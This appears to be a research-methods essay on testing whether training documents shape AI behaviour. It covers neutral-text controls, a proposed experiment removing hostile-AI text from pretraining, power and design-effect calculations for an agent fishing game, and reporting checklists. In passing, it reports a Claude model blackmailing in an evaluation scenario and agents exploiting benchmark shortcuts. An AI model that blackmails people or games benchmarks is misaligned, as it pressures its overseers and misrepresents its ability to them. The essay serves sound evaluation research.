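The most important control is training on an equal amount of neutral text. Kutasov and colleagues' comparison lacks this control, so it cannot separate the effect of the documents' message from other effects of more training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) includes it. In that study, models choose a ship for a trading run and can either follow a fictional charter or pick the cheapest crew. Before fine-tuning, some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others trained on the same number of tokens of unrelated text.

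In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19 per cent if it had trained on unrelated text, so the documents' effect was 34 percentage points. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the rates were 37 and 26 per cent, an effect of 11 points.

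If the added documents are stories about a kind AI, another group of models should train on stories of the same length from the same generator, but about kind people and with no AI, because unrelated web text doesn't control for style. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show another way to match style in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about different statements of intended values, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could adopt different values, and the presence of documents about values can't explain that difference.

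Style and subject may also explain a conflict between the studies' results. Tice and colleagues added 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These stories had much less effect than documents that resembled the test questions, whereas Kutasov and colleagues' stories clearly helped. The stories, models and tests all differed, so it isn't clear which of them caused the conflict.

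The fine-tuning that follows the documents needs as much care as the documents. In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives, and the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit, the rate fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as much as before. So if added documents seem to have no effect, fine-tuning may have overridden them. The first two explanations for Claude's blackmail also remain possible, since a small share of bad examples in post-training could be enough to cause it.

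Each condition needs several training runs with different random seeds. If blackmail rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, and each condition has three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two conditions is about ±14 points. A drop as large as the one Tice and colleagues found on their covered questions would be barely distinguishable from zero.

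General capability checks matter more for agents than for two-option questions. A model too weak to understand a two-option question tends to choose each option about 50 per cent of the time, so lost ability can't explain a fall to 9 per cent. But a weaker agent may refrain from blackmail just because it never connects the email about the affair with the one about the wipe. The researcher should ask it about both facts in a separate copy of the episode, and also give it an ordinary office task. In Tice and colleagues' study, adding documents about well-behaved AIs throughout training lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 0.49 to 0.45. They call this drop minimal, but the score on one reasoning benchmark fell from 0.66 to 0.55.

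The tests should also include situations unlike those in the added text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on scenarios like the test. A study that measured only blackmail would have missed this difference.

### An experiment that removes the suspected text

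Testing the claim about evil AI properly would require an open-data model capable of the email task and a corpus search to find the suspected documents. The researcher would then pretrain four versions, with several seeds each:

| Version | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| No hostile AI | Stories and articles that portray AI as hostile or bent on survival |
| Fewer human villains | The same amount of similar writing about people who threaten or blackmail others |
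| Random removal | The same amount of text, chosen at random |

New text from the same general sources would replace any removed text, so that every version trains on the same number of tokens without extra repetition. All versions would then get the same fine-tuning, with transcripts checked for threats and hostile AIs.

If blackmail fell only in the version without hostile AI, that would be strong evidence for Anthropic's claim. If it fell about as much in the version with fewer human villains, the behaviour would probably have a broader source in writing about threats and revenge. If blackmail stayed as common in every version, the source might be spread over too many kinds of text for any one removal to matter, or the corpus search might have missed too many relevant documents. Removing the documents from mid-training alone would require much less computing power, but a null result would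 be weak evidence about pretraining, because the model would already have been trained on many similar stories.

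## Sizing, analysing and reporting a combined study

Few research groups can afford to pretrain several versions of a model, but most can combine the cheaper controls in one study. For example, an agent might play an invented game in which it and three partners, each controlled by a fixed program, fish in the same lake for ten seasons. Each season the agent takes a small or a large catch, without knowing which season is the last. The fish left in the lake breed, so small catches earn the agent more over the whole game. In pilot runs the agent usually takes small catches, and the researcher wants to know why.

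The study varies three things, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells:

- **Names:** one version talks about a lake, fish and catches, and the other puts new names on the same rules.
- **Payoffs:** in one version the stock grows back slowly. In the other the lake refills before every season, so a large catch always earns more and harms nobody.
- **Training stage:** a base model and its post-trained version both play, from a prompt that either can continue.

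The study rotates the labels and order of the two catches in every cell. Before the main runs, a familiarity probe in separate conversations tests whether the model still recognises the game under its new names. If it does, the study needs invented rules.

### Predictions before data

The researcher should write down what each explanation predicts before the first run, because almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of AI measurement bodies, describes preregistration as also including the review of draft reports before testing starts.

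This table gives the expected share of small catches. The middle four columns are for the post-trained model.

| Explanation | Slow regrowth, familiar names | Slow regrowth, new names | Full refill, familiar names | Full refill, new names | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names cue a remembered solution | High | High or lower | High | Lower | Same pattern, if pretraining taught the solution |
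| The model works from the stated rules | High | High | Low | Low | Same pattern, if it can follow the rules |
| Pretraining left a general lean towards sharing | High | High | High | High | High in all four cells |
| Post-training added that lean | High | High | High | High | Lower in all four cells |

The full-refill game is the most informative because an agent relying on memory would take a different catch from one following the stated rules. With slow regrowth, both would take a small catch, so an agent that normally relies on memory may work out the same answer when the names change. With full refill, an agent relying on a remembered solution takes small catches that cost it money, and new names should make these rarer. If the new names instead confused an agent that normally follows the rules, and it chose at random, it would take more small catches.

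Some results would leave the question open:

| Result | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|
| Small catches are common in every cell at both stages | A general lean predicts this, and so does recognising the problem from its rules |
| Small catches are common with familiar names and near half with new ones, whatever the payoffs | The names may cue memory, or the agent may have a general lean and be unable to follow the new names |
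| The base model is near half in every cell | It may not be using the rules, so it provides no baseline for post-training |
| The cells in a comparison are all above 95 or all below 5 per cent | There is too little room for a difference |

A quiz on the rules, in a separate copy of the episode, can show whether trouble following them explains the results near half.

### How many decisions

The study has two main questions: whether familiar names raise the post-trained model's share of small catches when the lake refills, and whether this effect is larger after post-training than before. The first requires the difference between two cells, and the second requires comparing two such differences, which takes four cells.

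Suppose the smallest effect worth finding is 10 percentage points, and the researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent level. The effect must then be at least 2.8 standard errors, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. A single decision has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. The number of independent decisions per cell is therefore

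- simple difference: 2.8² × (2 × 0.25) / 0.10² = 392
- difference between differences: 2.8² × (4 × 0.25) / 0.10² = 784.

The question about training stages needs twice as many decisions in each of twice as many cells, or 3,136 in total instead of 784.

Matching can reduce these numbers. If every cell uses the same starting stocks and partner programs, the researcher can compare matched episodes, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for models that answer the same questions. With equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 between matched scores halves the variance of a simple difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but its own figures give a half.)

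### Ten decisions in one episode

These calculations assume independent decisions, but an agent that took a small catch in season three will probably take another in season four. If each episode has m decisions with an average correlation of ρ, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. With ten decisions per episode and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the study needs 784 × 3.7 ≈ 2,900 decisions per cell, or 290 episodes.

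| Correlation | Design effect | Episodes per cell, simple difference | Episodes per cell, difference between differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 39 | 78 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 74 | 149 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 145 | 290 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 251 | 502 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 392 | 784 |

A pilot should supply the correlation, and 0.3 is not an especially cautious guess. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran search agents up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks. The correlation between attempts at the same question ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. The correlation between moves within a game may differ, but there is no reason to expect it to be lower.

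Longer episodes help little. Doubling the game to 20 seasons raises the design effect to 6.7, so each cell still needs about 263 episodes. Mustahsan and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, where a fixed budget is better spent on more questions than on more attempts at each. However, one of their standard-error formulas treats every attempt as independent. With 64 attempts per question and a correlation of 0.5 between them, it would give a standard error √(1 + 63 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7 times too small for a claim that generalises to similar questions.

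Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this problem, because it can turn a slight preference into a fixed choice. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and NAAIMES warns that outputs can vary even at zero.

### What the results apply to

The unit of analysis is whatever the researcher counts as one independent observation, and it determines how far the results generalise. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the American standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. The second estimate is less certain because it has to allow for the choice of questions. An agent study has more levels than that:

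| What the study samples many of | What it can generalise to |
|---|---|
| Decisions within one episode | Play within that episode's history |
| Episodes | More games with the same model and prompt |
| Prompt wordings | Other descriptions of the same game |
| Model lineages | Other models |

Prompt wording is the easiest level for researchers to add. With 290 episodes per cell, the difference between the two stages has a standard error of about 3.6 points for one wording. If the true difference also varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error for a claim about wordings in general is √(3.6² + 8²) ≈ 8.8 points. A study with one wording could then reliably detect only effects of about 25 points or more. Spreading the same episodes over 20 wordings lowers the standard error to √(3.6² + 8²/20) ≈ 4.0 points and the smallest detectable effect to about 11.

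The researcher should choose the unit of inference before calculating the sample size. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) planned its statistical power around repeated runs, then made the task its unit of inference, so no calculation had justified its sample of 36 tasks. Given this, it was right to report the smallest effects it could have detected.

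Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole units. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), for example, resamples complete board-game matches 5,000 times. The usual normal approximation becomes unreliable with few units, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred data points.

Model lineages are the hardest unit to collect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a minimum of roughly 50 clusters for standard cluster methods. It states that with 11 to 20 models, a nominal 5 per cent test gives false positives 8 to 12 per cent of the time. A study with a handful of lineages should show the results for each one separately, since even with seven, the sign test in the study by Liu, Du and colleagues was inconclusive.

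A regression can't make up for missing lineages, and its results also depend on which effects it allows to vary. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) analysed 1,200 rule-discovery games by 12 models with a regression that gave each model its own baseline success rate but assumed that a player's strategy had the same effect in every model. In the fishing study, the regression should let the effect of names vary between lineages, because that variation limits what the study can claim about other models.

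### Groups of interacting copies

If all four players were copies of the model, the whole group would be one observation. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) let eight copies of a model talk in pairs for 30 rounds. The copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire then shifted about 0.9 points more, summed over five traits, than those of copies that had the same private briefings but no conversation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each group is a single replicate.

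This rule is sound for agents that read each other's messages, but the shift is weaker evidence for the rule than it appears. Copies that wrote privately for as long as others conversed shifted about 0.7 points more than copies that did neither, and the difference between conversation and private writing wasn't significant. The design effect also depends on how alike the members of one group become, which an average shift doesn't measure.

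Treating groups as units sets a minimum on their number. Six groups can be split into two sets of three in 20 ways, so an exact two-sided test with three groups per condition can't give a p-value below 2/20 = 0.10, however large the effect. With four groups per condition, there are 70 possible splits and the minimum p-value is about 0.03.

### When new names seem to change nothing

Suppose new names lower the share of small catches by 4 points in the full-refill game. With 290 episodes per cell, the standard error of this simple difference is about 2.5 points, so the drop isn't significant. But the 95 per cent interval runs from a 1-point rise to a 9-point drop. A true drop of 8 points fits the data as well as no drop does, so the result doesn't show that the names are irrelevant.

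*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this argument about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, since a small enough test will never find a difference. It recommends an equivalence test, in which the researcher declares a margin in advance, such as 5 points, then tests whether the difference is significantly above −5 and significantly below +5. In practice, the researcher checks that the 90 per cent interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. Here the interval runs from about 0 to 8, so the study has not shown equivalence.

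Showing equivalence usually takes more data than detecting a difference. Even if the names had no effect, a study with 290 episodes per cell would have only about a one-in-four chance of passing the equivalence test. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 1,713 independent decisions per cell, or 634 episodes per cell with the same within-episode correlation of 0.3.

The equivalence margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the gap between its top group of models and the next was 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows a problem to avoid. It claims equivalence within 5 points from three run-level averages, but elsewhere treats a 5-point difference as meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the two claims are compatible, so the test can't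 rule out an effect the paper considers meaningful.

A researcher who set no margin can still report which effect sizes the data rule out, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does. In the fishing example, the data rule out an effect of more than about 8 points.

### Limits of the scale and repeated testing

When training stages start from different levels, a comparison between them can depend on the scale. A fall from 90 to 80 per cent and a fall from 50 to 40 are both 10 points, but in log-odds the first is 0.81 and the second 0.41. The size of the fall therefore differs between the stages in log-odds but not in percentage points. The researcher should choose the scale in advance and use a pilot to adjust the payoffs until the main cells are well away from 0 and 100 per cent. The final data should exclude the pilot games.

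Eight cells also allow 28 pairwise comparisons. If the tests were independent and nothing had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76 per cent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those a researcher might not have reported.

The fishing study needs a milder correction because it has only two main questions. Holm's method compares the smaller p-value with 0.025 and, if it is below that, compares the larger with 0.05. P-values of 0.02 and 0.04 would both count as significant, but with 0.03 and 0.04 neither would. Keeping 80 per cent power at the 0.025 level takes about 350 episodes per cell instead of 290. The report should label all other comparisons as exploratory.

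### Changes during the study

A provider can update a closed model between two cells, and the update will look like an effect of the experiment. Zheng and colleagues disclose that their interacting DeepSeek groups ran under the identifier "deepseek-chat" and the groups without interaction under "deepseek-v4-flash", and that they did not record the exact revisions. Their DeepSeek comparison may therefore be between two different models.

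Running the cells in random order over the same few days spreads any change during that time across all of them. Repeating a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of each day can reveal such changes. The study should also use one provider, because NAAIMES warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or levels of compression.

The scaffold also needs to stay fixed. If a bug forces a change, the safest remedy is to rerun every cell. When that costs too much, the researcher can measure the change's effect by playing matched games with the old and new scaffolds. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* includes 24 such pairs within the Qwen family.

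Invalid actions can create a false result even when nothing changes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), a study of the board game Risk, reports invalid moves and fallbacks (the default moves that software makes for the agent) alongside wins. If 8 per cent of answers in the fishing game are invalid and the software replaces each with a small catch, the replacements add 8 percentage points to the apparent share of small catches. A simple check is to count all invalid answers as small catches, then as large ones, and see whether the conclusion holds in both cases.

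### What to report

Official guidance only partly covers studies like this one. NAAIMES excludes agent evaluations and tests of how a model tends to behave, although it says that many of its practices apply to agents. A draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) includes agents but deals only with automated benchmarks. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) gives a fuller checklist for psychology experiments on language models, including the stopping rule, query dates and raw outputs.

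The records should let a reader check exposure, use and effect separately. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that exploit benchmark shortcuts by keeping the task specification, the full episode, the submitted work, the score and, where possible, a comparison run without the shortcut.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier, provider, dates of the first and last runs, and the base model behind each post-trained version |
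| Knowledge cutoff | The stated cutoff, the measured one and the questions used to measure it |
| Tool access | Web search, code, files and any memory kept between episodes |
| Scaffold and settings | Code version, full prompts, temperature, reasoning effort and output limit |
| Familiarity probe | Questions, scoring rule and results, including those for made-up games |
| Mappings | Every set of names and labels, how the researcher drew them and the check that the rules stayed the same |
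| Plan | Dated predictions, main comparisons, equivalence margin, stopping rule and any later changes |
| Sample | Numbers of decisions, episodes, wordings and lineages, with the measured correlation within episodes |
| Invalid actions | Their share in each cell, what the software did with them and the results under both extreme assumptions |
| Logs | Complete inputs, outputs and game states, including failed and excluded runs |
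| Search for exposure | Corpora and index versions, search strings, dates, number of documents read and any training data that was not open to search |
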